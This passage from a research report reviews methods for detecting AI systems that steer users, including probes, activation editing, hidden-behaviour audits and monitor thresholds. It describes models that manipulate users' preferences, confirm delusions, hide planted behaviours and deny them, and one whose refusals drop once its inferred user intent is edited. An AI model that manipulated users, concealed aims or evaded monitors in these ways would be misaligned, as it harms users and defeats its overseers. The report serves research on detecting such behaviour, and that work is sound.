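*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* used these data to find out which accounts gained from the algorithm. The researchers matched each of 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one and counted how many of the 376 had each account in their feeds. Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones, while the Associated Press appeared in 52 chronological feeds and 12 algorithmic ones. Right-leaning accounts gained in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents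 alike.

Their explanation that right-leaning accounts gained because of their behavior is based on a regression on 2,667 accounts. The regression controlled for how much agitating and political content an account posted, its type of verification, and whether Musk had replied to or reposted it. With these controls, right-leaning accounts no longer gained relative to neutral ones. Left-leaning accounts still lost, so the controls did not remove the whole political difference.

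Switching the algorithm on caused the change in whose posts appeared, since everything else stayed the same. The explanation is less certain, partly because Musk may have replied to accounts that the algorithm had already made prominent. Even if the explanation is right, users still see a tilted feed.

Counterfactual feeds show what a system would display, but not what users would click on or come to believe. A chronological feed is also an imperfect substitute for a feed without the algorithm's influence if the algorithm has already affected whom people follow, as it had in the later experiment on X.

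### Predicting how preferences would shift

Ideally, developers would know how a recommender will change its users before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting this from logs of what past recommenders offered and what people chose.

The researchers train a neural network on users' interaction histories to estimate what a user will prefer at the next step. They can't observe preferences directly, so they assume that people usually pick what they like best but sometimes pick something else. The network learns to output preferences that would make the user's actual next choice likely under that assumption. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it offer items to a simulated user, use the network to predict the choice, add the choice to the history, and repeat. This forecasts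 how preferences would develop under a system that nobody has used yet.

People's tastes change even when nothing steers them, so the forecast needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the preferences that the same users would develop if the recommender offered items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. They then ask how much a user would have valued the items she chose if she had her initial preferences or the natural ones. If she likes those items now but would have disliked them in both cases, the recommender may have changed her preferences in a way that serves its objective.

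The idea was tested on simulated users whose true preferences were known. These users were designed to be more predictable when they held certain preferences, which gave a recommender that plans ahead an incentive to shift them toward those preferences.

| Recommender trained for | Value of chosen items by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
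| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement did best by the usual measure because it had shifted its users towards preferences that were easy to satisfy. Their choices had no value when judged by the preferences they started with. Adding the two baselines to the training objective largely prevented this shift but reduced engagement.

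These figures use the true preferences. A company would have to rely on the network's estimates, which understated the damage. They put the value of the long-term recommender's items at 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural ones, when the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. The estimates still ranked that recommender below the one with the penalty, so the method might show which of two systems shifts people more, even if it cannot measure how much more.

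The method is harder to apply to real logs because it needs the right rule linking preferences to choices, and a company can only check whether the rule predicts choices. The theorem by Biechy and colleagues shows that quite different inner states can produce identical choices. The random feed is also a strange standard for what is natural, since people without a recommender don't choose films at random. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real preferences depend on beliefs about the world that the simulation leaves out.

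### Comparing users of one model version

When a company releases a new model to everyone at once, it has no untreated group. Usage may rise afterwards because the model is better, or because of the advertising and press coverage around the release. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) suggests comparing people who use the same version for different things.

A new model improves more at some tasks than at others. Suppose it scores 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. Someone who spends 90% of her time on coding and the rest on writing experiences an average quality of 4.35, while someone with the opposite mix experiences 3.83. Both saw the same advertisements, so if the coder becomes more active than the writer, after adjusting for how active each was before, the difference in quality may be the reason. Tribbia measures each person's mix of tasks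 in the first seven weeks and keeps it fixed, because people may shift towards tasks the new model does well.

In a test on synthetic data for 100,000 users, with three model versions and a known effect of quality on activity, the estimator recovered 81% to 88% of that effect. Ignoring the version differences recovered only 63%, and updating the task mix every week recovered 62%. Most of the estimator's shortfall arose because seven weeks of use are a noisy measure of what somebody normally does. A standard correction for such noise brought the estimate to 102% of the true effect. However, the same correction made the estimates for two other outcomes worse. For the risk of losing a user, it raised the estimate from 136% of the true effect to 158%. With real data, nobody would know whether the correction had improved the estimate.

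The method's most important assumption is that, after adjusting for subscription and earlier activity, coders and writers differ in activity only because of model quality. The synthetic data could not test this assumption because they were built to satisfy it. Real programmers may well use an assistant more every month because their employers encourage it. Tribbia acknowledges that such a difference would break the method.

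The estimator measures engagement, which can rise because a model is more useful or because it flatters people. One could adapt it to steering by replacing quality with the rate of a suspect behaviour. If an update made the travel assistant promote the chain more for weekend trips but not for business trips, an analyst could compare travellers by the trips they used to book. An experiment would still be needed to confirm the result, because weekend and business travellers differ in many other ways.

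### Counting patterns in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest published search for harmful influence in chatbot logs, makes no causal comparison. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for three risks: that the user would form a distorted view of reality, hand over moral judgments to Claude, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

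The risk of a distorted view of reality was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion, for example that the government is plotting against the user, or presents invented information as fact. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

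These figures measure how often a pattern occurs. They do not measure what Claude caused, because the study has no counterfactual baseline. Claude rarely invented claims outright. Most often, users brought a suspicion, asked Claude to confirm it, and built on the confirmation. Some of them would have become just as convinced after talking to a friend or reading a forum, and others might have dropped the idea if Claude had disagreed. Sharma and colleagues are careful to speak of the potential for distortion, but in 0.048% of conversations they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it or thanking Claude for opening her eyes. They consider this a lower bound, since people seldom report back. It could also overstate Claude's effect, because a user who thanks Claude for confirming her belief may have held it already.

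Estimated rates of rare patterns are also sensitive to rating errors. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time on a four-level scale, which is good agreement for most purposes. But if the model wrongly rated 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, about two thirds of the severe cases would be false alarms. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

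Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. This timing does not establish that the new models caused the increase, which was gradual. The mix of people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. A shift towards riskier topics does not explain all of the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any one cause.

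Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to others, so a company that trained on such ratings could reinforce the behaviour, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-4o. The researchers therefore tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite risky answers. The answers that the model scored highly were about as risky as answers chosen at random, so this scoring model did not reinforce the behaviour much, but it did not discourage it either.

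Anthropic could turn such a log into causal evidence by storing a second answer to some of the messages. The analyst would need to select conversations by what the user wrote, because selecting them by how Claude replied would make the sample depend on the cause being studied. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a request to confirm a persecution story, and in a third of these one of Claude's two answers agrees and the other objects. A log of 1.5 million conversations would then yield 500 usable pairs. If about half of the users go on to repeat the belief, 500 pairs are enough to detect a difference of roughly 12 percentage points in that rate between users who saw agreement and users who saw an objection.

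## Probes and other evidence from inside the model

Interaction logs record what an assistant wrote. The operator, or anyone running a model whose weights are public, can also record its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a conversation. If the travel assistant infers that a user is rich or easily led before it recommends a hotel, the activations may contain traces of that inference even when the answer doesn't mention it.

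### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer it represents every token, which is a word or part of a word, by a long list of numbers. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, the list has 5,120 entries. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns such a list, h, into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

It multiplies each number by a weight in w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to map the total to a value between 0 and 1.

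To build a probe for whether the travel assistant represents a user as rich, a researcher needs conversations with users she has labelled as rich or not. She runs them through the model, saves the activations at one layer, often at the last token, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the rich users and low for the others. The model stays the same. She then measures the probe's accuracy on conversations she held back. A hundred examples of each kind can be enough, and running the finished probe takes almost no extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

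If a probe accurately predicts users' wealth from a model's activations, the activations contain information about wealth. But the model computes them from the conversation, so they can't contain anything about a particular user that doesn't follow from the text. If a user mentions her yacht, a probe can detect wealth from almost any encoding of her message. The model also may not use the information. Its activations probably reveal whether she spells "colour" with a u, but that need not affect which hotel it recommends.

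To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change it and see whether the answer changes. They add a vector to the activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + N · v

Here v might point from the average activations for poor users to the average for rich ones, and N sets how far to shift the activations. The user's words stay the same, so if the assistant now recommends a grand hotel instead of a hostel, something along that direction affects its recommendations. Researchers call this "activation steering", but "editing" is less confusing here because the researcher is steering the model, while this report is about models steering their users.

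Any large enough disturbance can alter an answer, so a good experiment also tries random vectors of the same length and vectors for unrelated traits. Even then, v may encode more than the trait it is labelled with. If the rich users in the training conversations mostly wrote about luxury travel, adding v may push the model towards the subject of luxury without changing any estimate it has of the user's income.

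### Probes for persuasion

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on dialogues written by GPT-4o, with about 100 examples per class. One probe predicts whether a persuader succeeds. Five others each predict whether the person being persuaded scores high or low on one of the Big Five personality traits, and a seventh predicts whether the persuader appeals to logic, emotion or credibility. The researchers tested the probes on conversations in which people asked others to donate to charity and on dialogues in which GPT models tried to persuade each other.

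The first probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen successful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On the GPT dialogues, the probe did poorly for most of the conversation, then reached a perfect 1.0 at the second-to-last turn, by which point the other side had usually announced a decision. On the charity conversations, which average 20 turns, it did best at turns 8 to 12, when people typically said whether they would give, and worse afterwards. In one failed attempt, the predicted chance of success fell when the person refused and rose again when the two wished each other a nice day.

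The probe seems to detect when someone announces a decision. That could help an analyst find where someone agreed in a long transcript, but it doesn't help detect influence the user never mentions. Asking the same Llama model directly whether the persuasion had worked produced peaks nearly identical to the probe's, at roughly the same turns.

The other probes are harder to judge. No method was consistently best at predicting personality. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly on which strategy a persuader was using, so the researchers compared the strategy probe with GPT-4.1 Nano instead. That comparison measures agreement between two models that could both be wrong.

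The more basic difficulty for detecting steering is that the researchers ran all the conversations through Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that had written none of them. Their probes are in effect text classifiers built on Llama. In the original charity conversations the persuader was human, so no model's activations could have contained the persuader's plan. Jaipersaud and colleagues used a stand-in for convenience, and expect such probes to be most useful on the model doing the persuading. Even a probe that recognized tactics perfectly might be a poor guide to their effect, since in the PUPPET experiment detected manipulation did not predict how far people's beliefs moved.

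### What a model infers about its user

An assistant must infer a user's traits before it can tailor its pitch to that user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such inferences in Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama role-play 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation they appended a sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and trained probes on the activations at its last token. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

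They also edited the activations. For each trait they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each, pushing the model towards opposite values of the trait. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to its trait value. It got 28 to 30 of the 30 pairs right, where guessing would average 15. The vectors used for these edits came from a second set of probes, trained on activations from the end of the user's message. These probes were slightly worse than the first set at reading the traits but better for changing the answers.

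One of the edits changed a chatbot's travel advice. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers lowered the user's inferred socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A traveller who received only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that the first existed.

The probes' high accuracy was weak evidence. In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg fitted a classifier to the same role-played conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, and it did about as well as the probes.

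| Trait | Probe | Word counts, whole conversation | Word counts, user's messages only | Word counts, trained on GPT-3.5's role-play and tested on Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | No data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

All four probes score within the margin of error of the word counts. The last column suggests that some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the conversations, because a word-count classifier trained on GPT-3.5's portrayals of women was much less reliable at recognizing Llama's.

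Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the available room it fills:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the accuracy that simple features of the text achieve, and the ceiling is the accuracy that the full input would allow. For gender, the floor is 0.92 and the ceiling is 1, so a probe at 0.94 closes a quarter of the gap, but the gap is so narrow that sampling error could account for all of it. The accuracies therefore can't establish that Llama has a model of its user, nor can they rule one out, because the role-players wrote the trait into nearly every conversation.

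Other probes pass this test easily. Earlier researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using sentences that compare numbers, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97, while word counts scored 0.49, about chance, so the activations must have supplied information beyond wording. A comparable test of user models would need conversations in which the trait can be inferred from what the user writes but not from particular words.

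This criticism does not apply to the editing results, because they do not depend on the probes' accuracy. The other objection still applies, because the vectors may have directly changed the subject or tone of an answer rather than the model's representation of who was asking.

### Rewriting the inferred user

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for the model's own answers to questions about its users, whether or not those answers are true. They use no role-play or labels. They took tens of thousands of prompts, about half from real conversations and half from a collection of adversarial requests, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about each user. The questions covered 13 traits, such as income, trust in AI and whether the user's intent was benign.

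They then train two small maps. The first compresses the model's activations at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, and the second writes those numbers into another copy of the model, which sees the question but not the conversation. Training adjusts both maps until the copy answers as the original did. The 128 numbers are the copy's only source of information about the user, so they have to contain whatever the original inferred.

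In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the compressed state changed the model's answer about a trait to the desired value 78% of the time. An edit of the same size to the raw activations did so 21% of the time, and a random one 13%. As a side effect, the edits changed an average of 37% of the answers about the other 12 traits.

The researchers then gave the model harmful requests and edited only the inferred intent, from adversarial towards benign. Refusals fell from 98% to 62%, although the requests were identical. Random vectors and edits to the user's gender had much weaker effects. This is far better evidence that a model uses what it infers than any probe accuracy.

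Holmov and colleagues conclude that refusal depends partly on who the model takes the user to be, but their edit may have made the request seem harmless without making the user seem more trustworthy. The users the model took to be adversarial were presumably mostly those who asked for harmful things, so the direction that separates them from other users may also encode how harmful a request seems. The directions for a hostile manner, distrust of AI and low tolerance of errors also nearly coincided with the one for intent, so the edit was not specific to intent.

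The study also gives a reason to distrust probes trained on artificial examples. Probes trained on prompts that opened with an explicit cue to the user's trait had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the inferences the model drew from natural prompts. (F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.) Probes trained on those natural inferences scored about 0.7.

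An edit of this kind could help explain targeted manipulation. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings encouraged harmful plans only in simulated users who seemed gullible or dependent. If editing the model's internal representation of such a user from dependent to independent stopped the encouragement, the representation of dependence would be a cause of the behaviour, not just something a probe can detect alongside it.

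### Testing dependence on gender and race

An auditor who suspects that the travel assistant treats women differently can change "he" to "she" in a request and compare the answers. But a model may also infer gender from a job or a hobby, which changing the pronoun leaves in place. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) edit the model's internal representation instead. They estimate a direction for gender from texts with more or less gendered language. For each test case, they replace the activations' existing component along that direction with a controlled amount λ, which they vary from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The slope of the output against λ measures how much the model depends on gender.

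They applied this to simulated decisions. When Llama-3.1-8B assessed loan applicants, changing the stated gender moved the predicted chance of bad credit by less than one percentage point, while the internal test gave a slope of five points, to the disadvantage of men. Saul-7B, a model built for legal texts, decided whether to convict a defendant based on a single utterance in either African American or mainstream white English. Conviction rates for the two dialects differed by less than three points, but the internal slope for race was about 20 points. On university admissions and medical questions, both methods found little bias in most models, so the internal test doesn't find dependence everywhere.

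The 20 points describe the change from a neutral representation to an extreme one, which few real cases may reach, so they don't estimate how many more black defendants the model would convict. They also depend on how the researchers found the direction for race. A second vector, taken from texts in which people wrote about their racial identity, gave a slope of 4.6 for the same model and task. The two vectors agree on the sign, but the external test gave inconsistent signs. When the researchers stated the defendant's race outright instead of using dialect, the gap reversed and white defendants fared worse by nearly 15 points.

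Cyberey and colleagues also found that when they added stronger indirect clues to gender to the text, the external measures moved closer to the internal ones. The pronoun test had therefore missed a dependence that real inputs can trigger. An auditor could use the internal test to detect such a dependence, then look for the kinds of message that trigger it and measure its effect on those.

### Finding behaviours that researchers planted

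Auditors need a suspicion before they can make these edits, and those auditing a commercial assistant may not have one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an automated investigator finds a hidden behaviour when nobody tells it what to look for. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours. Some of these are forms of steering, such as flattering users, drawing them into an emotional attachment, or summarizing information in ways that promote the model itself. Each behaviour appears in four models, because there were two ways of instilling it and two ways of training the model not to admit it.

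The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned each target, sometimes with an additional tool, and then submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools were external ones that used another language model to write many varied prompts for the target and then returned the results. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

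Tools that read or edit activations helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the 14 models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the 28 models trained more thoroughly not to confess. With one tool, which edited the target's activations to make it more honest, success fell to 22.3% across all the models. The edited targets often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

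An internal tool could still greatly improve the investigator's success rate on a particular model. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts when it relied on conversation. It succeeded in 8 with a tool that breaks activations into interpretable features, one of which concerned regulation, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. With the best external tools, it succeeded in 15.

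Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion appear in ordinary answers, and the investigator reliably found them just by talking to the model. Selective behaviour was much harder to find. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Conversation rarely exposed this, and none of the internal tools helped. The investigator succeeded with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The users it invented kept saying that they worked at Anthropic, and from this the investigator learned whom to pose as. The same method might reveal what sort of person a manipulative assistant has learned to target.

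The success rates do not measure how often such an audit would flag an innocent model, because the investigator can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than influence that emerges gradually from a reward. Both kinds of tool could therefore do worse on a commercial assistant that learned to favour a hotel chain from millions of bookings.

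### Evidence of intention

A probe can learn only the distinction in its labels. If researchers label conversations by whether they told the model to persuade, the probe may detect the instruction, the writing style it produces, or an aim to persuade, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which. The audits have the same limitation. Finding that a model encourages emotional attachment does not establish that it aims to do so, and a slope for race could come from correlations in the training text. In AuditBench, we can be sure only that the researchers who planted the behaviour intended it.

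*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) comes closer to detecting a hidden aim. In a secret instruction, Amram told a chat model that it wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, and that it should act helpfully. The model then answered everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do after getting too much change from a cashier. Amram discarded every answer that showed a visible sign of the instruction. He then tested whether the base model, the version not yet trained as an assistant, could tell the remaining answers from those of a chat model without the instruction.

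The base model does not read the other model's activations. It calculates how probable each answer x would be after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to do harm (A), and after a neutral description (B). The evidence from one answer is

Λ = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

A single answer carries little information, but the sum over 30 answers separated the two sources with an AUROC of 0.94. When asked directly which instruction had produced the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the chat model that wrote them scored 0.36. The base model also distinguished a secret goal of causing harm from a secret goal of becoming the user's closest friend, with an AUROC of 0.88.

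An auditor could apply this to the travel assistant by comparing "secretly wants to fill this chain's rooms" with a neutral description over a few dozen answers. She would have to name the suspected aim beforehand, and if she is an outsider, a positive result would mainly give her a reason to demand the operator's instructions. Amram detected the trace of an instruction, which is evidence about whoever wrote it. The instructed model behaved no worse than the ordinary one, even when tests gave it the chance to do harm, so nothing suggests that it was acting on the aim it was given.

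Editing activations might improve the intention test of Ward and colleagues. Telling an assistant that the user has already booked the chain also reveals that she likes it. An evaluator who found the internal representation of "already booked" could instead switch it on without adding a sentence. But Holmov and colleagues found that edits also affect other traits, so this version could introduce other unintended hints.

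### Rare behaviour and false alarms

A probe that monitors every conversation can raise far more false alarms than correct ones when the steering it looks for is rare. Severe distortion of a user's view of reality occurred in 0.076% of the Claude conversations that Anthropic's researchers examined, or 760 in a million. If a probe catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises 608 correct alarms and about 9,990 false ones per million conversations, so only about 6% of its alarms are correct.

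| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms per million conversations | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 608 | 9,992 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 608 | 999 | 38% |
| 0.01% | 608 | 100 | 86% |

The lower rows make the probe look better than it is, because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the probe miss more real cases. It is hard to tell how many more from the AUROC, which most papers report. If one harmless conversation in ten scores higher than every case of steering, and all the others score lower, the AUROC is 0.90, which looks good, but any threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% catches no steering.

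A high AUROC does not guarantee that a monitor will catch cases at the threshold an operator would actually use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that combine activations with features of the visible text. One, for high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957, and another, for whether a model was about to refuse, had 0.935. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, they caught 64% and 72% of cases, respectively. A third monitor used only activations to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions hidden in data it had read. Its AUROC was 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion.

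Checking a conversation repeatedly adds to the false alarms. If each check of a harmless conversation has a probability p of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and ten turns, this is 9.6%. The real figure will usually be lower because turns in the same conversation resemble each other, but an operator needs to measure it on whole conversations.

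To set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most α, an operator needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α) independent harmless examples. That is 59 examples for a rate of 5% and 299 for 1%. The operator needs the same number again for each group of users, such as teenagers, that is to have a separate guarantee. Meeting this minimum does not guarantee that the probe will catch any given amount of steering.

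### When the model changes

Companies update their models often, so a probe trained on one version is later applied to activations it was not fitted to. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set the threshold for 1% false alarms, then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probes or the threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, with the largest rise from 1.01% to 15.12%, and fell by at least half in one. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in those 11 comparisons, so a company that checked only AUROC would have missed the change in false alarms.

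An update to the model can raise nearly all of a probe's scores together. Harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, which is all the AUROC measures, but many more harmless prompts now exceed the old threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 15.12%, only 0.5% of a probe's alarms would be correct, even if it caught all 760 severe conversations in a million. To correct this, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them, which requires no new labels.

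Drift is an even bigger problem when operators use a probe to track steering over time. With 80% detection and 1% false alarms, the probe in the example flags 1.06% of all conversations. If an update doubled the amount of severe distortion, the flagged share would rise to 1.12%. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.06% would produce the same increase. Operators therefore have to reset the threshold after every update and measure the remaining false-alarm rate very precisely before they treat a change in the number of alarms as evidence that the assistant's behaviour has changed.

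### Probes in use at Google

The best-documented work on probes in a large commercial system concerns hacking, not steering. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. They compared their chosen probe with prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same requests, which cost more than 10,000 times as much.

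| Kind of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short requests for an attack | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that lead up to an attack | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

False alarms were about ten times as common for harmless security questions as for ordinary coding, because harmless security questions resemble harmful ones. A probe for steering would have the same problem with honest advice. An assistant that urges a user to see a doctor is trying to change her behaviour, and may use much the same language as one selling her a supplement.

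Very long texts were also a problem for probes that average their scores over the whole text, because a few relevant sentences barely change the average. The chosen probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. This would suit detecting steering, since a single sentence about unreliable independent hotels may be the only questionable part of an hour's conversation.

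Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining the two classifiers. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. In the example of severe distortion, suppose a second model reviewed the 10,600 flagged conversations and confirmed 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. That would leave about 547 real cases and 500 false ones, raising the share of correct alarms from 6% to 52%, provided the second model does not make the same mistakes as the first.

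Google had some advantages that a monitor for steering would lack. Security experts labelled many of the examples, and they can usually tell whether a request is for an attack. People find it much harder to agree on whether a reply is manipulative, as the two annotators in the experiment by Smith and colleagues showed. The Gemini probes are also applied only to users' messages, whereas steering occurs in the assistant's replies.

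Even if 94% of a probe's alarms are false, it can greatly reduce the work of finding cases to study. A random sample of 10,600 conversations would contain about eight cases of severe distortion, while the 10,600 that the probe flags contain about 600. To measure the effect of the assistant's replies, an operator could train a probe on the end of the user's message and store a second possible answer whenever the probe raises an alarm.

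## How the methods compare in statistical power and in what they can distinguish

Suppose the suspected behaviour makes the hotel assistant recommend the chain in 30% of its conversations instead of 20%. Suppose also that it raises the share of travellers booking through the assistant who choose the chain from 10% to 11%. These assumed figures are consistent if one in ten of the extra recommendations changes a booking.

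Call the two shares p₀ and p₁. The sample-size formula for 80% power, with each group's own variance, is

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

An experiment that splits travellers equally between the current assistant and a version without the suspected behaviour needs about 29,500 travellers in all, or about 14,700 per group (7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0979) / 0.01²).

In a 1% holdout, the other group is 99 times as large, so it adds almost nothing to the uncertainty. The holdout must contain 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0979/99) / 0.01² ≈ 7,100 travellers, out of about 713,000 in total. That total is 24 times the total for the equal split, but the operator has to change the product for only half as many people. An operator with 100,000 bookings would have 1,000 people in its holdout and could reliably detect only a rise of about 2.7 points or more.

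These figures include only travellers who book. If only 1% of users book during the test, comparing all users takes about 1.6 million people per group. Travel companies therefore run longer tests than social media companies do, and Sigerson and colleagues report that travel companies also look for other signs that someone intends to book. Such signs are risky in a study of steering, where users may click on the chain's page mainly because it is at the top of the list.

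If weighting reduces the effective sample in a log analysis to a tenth of the records, the analyst needs about 147,000 records per group. More records don't remove bias. If preferences missing from the log alone create a gap of one point, the analysis has an 80% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist, and with ten times the records it is almost certain to find one. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, in which a range of observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect of advertising, some with the wrong sign.

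An audit that compares recommendation rates of 30% and 20% needs 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.1² ≈ 290 independent accounts per group, about a fiftieth of the number needed to compare bookings. It needs fewer accounts because recommendations differ by ten points and bookings by only one. But the audit can't measure bookings, and asking ten questions from each of 29 accounts is not equivalent to using 290 independent accounts if the assistant keeps a memory of each account's earlier questions.

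Researchers who recruit travellers need 14,700 per group to detect the same one-point effect. Two groups of that size would have nearly three times as many participants as Google DeepMind's nine manipulation studies combined. If the researchers make the assistant pushier, so that 15% of travellers choose the chain, they need only 680 per group, but they are then testing a different assistant from the one that was deployed.

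A probe has no comparable figure because it classifies conversations rather than estimating an effect on bookings. It is limited by false alarms, which outnumber real cases when steering is rare, and by the supply of labelled examples. Estimating an 80% detection rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 confirmed cases of steering. If such cases were as rare as the severe distortions in the Claude conversations, people would have to read about 320,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 250.

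### What each method can separate

| Method | What it measures | Who can run it | Main source of error | Can it separate learned, intended and demand-driven influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet audit | What the system shows | Anyone who can open accounts | Behaviour written into the puppets | Demand in part, but not learned from intended |
| Randomized holdout | Average effect on real users | The operator, or outsiders if users can switch the feature off | Influence that persists in the held-out group or spreads to it | Demand yes; the others only if the versions differ in a single cause |
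| Experiment with recruited users | Effect on choices and beliefs in a set task | Researchers with enough money | Differences from ordinary use | Demand yes; the operator's intention only when the researchers wrote the instructions |
| Log analysis | Effect of a feature that varies between answers | The operator, or researchers with its data | Unrecorded reasons for the answer | Demand, if the operator stored alternative answers; otherwise unreliable |
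| Comparison of model versions | Effect of a training change | The developer | Chance differences between training runs | Learned influence yes, intention no |
| Intention test | Whether behaviour changes once an outcome is settled | Anyone who can repeat a conversation | Hints in the added sentence | The system's intention in part; not the operator's |
| Probe | Information in the activations | The operator, or anyone if the weights are public | Poor labels and false alarms | No |

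An audit only partly accounts for demand, because the system may be recommending what people with similar accounts usually ask for. Randomization in a holdout cancels out the bookings that would have happened anyway. Travellers may still have requested a few of the extra bookings by telling the assistant to stick to their loyalty programme, so the operator should ask about such wishes before the experiment starts. Comparing model versions can identify learned influence, but it can't show whether a manager chose the booking reward because it would favour the chain.

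Probes are marked "no" because editing activations can show that a model uses what it infers about a user, but not how the model learned to do this, or whether it uses the inference to change the user's mind or to find her a suitable room.

### Combining methods

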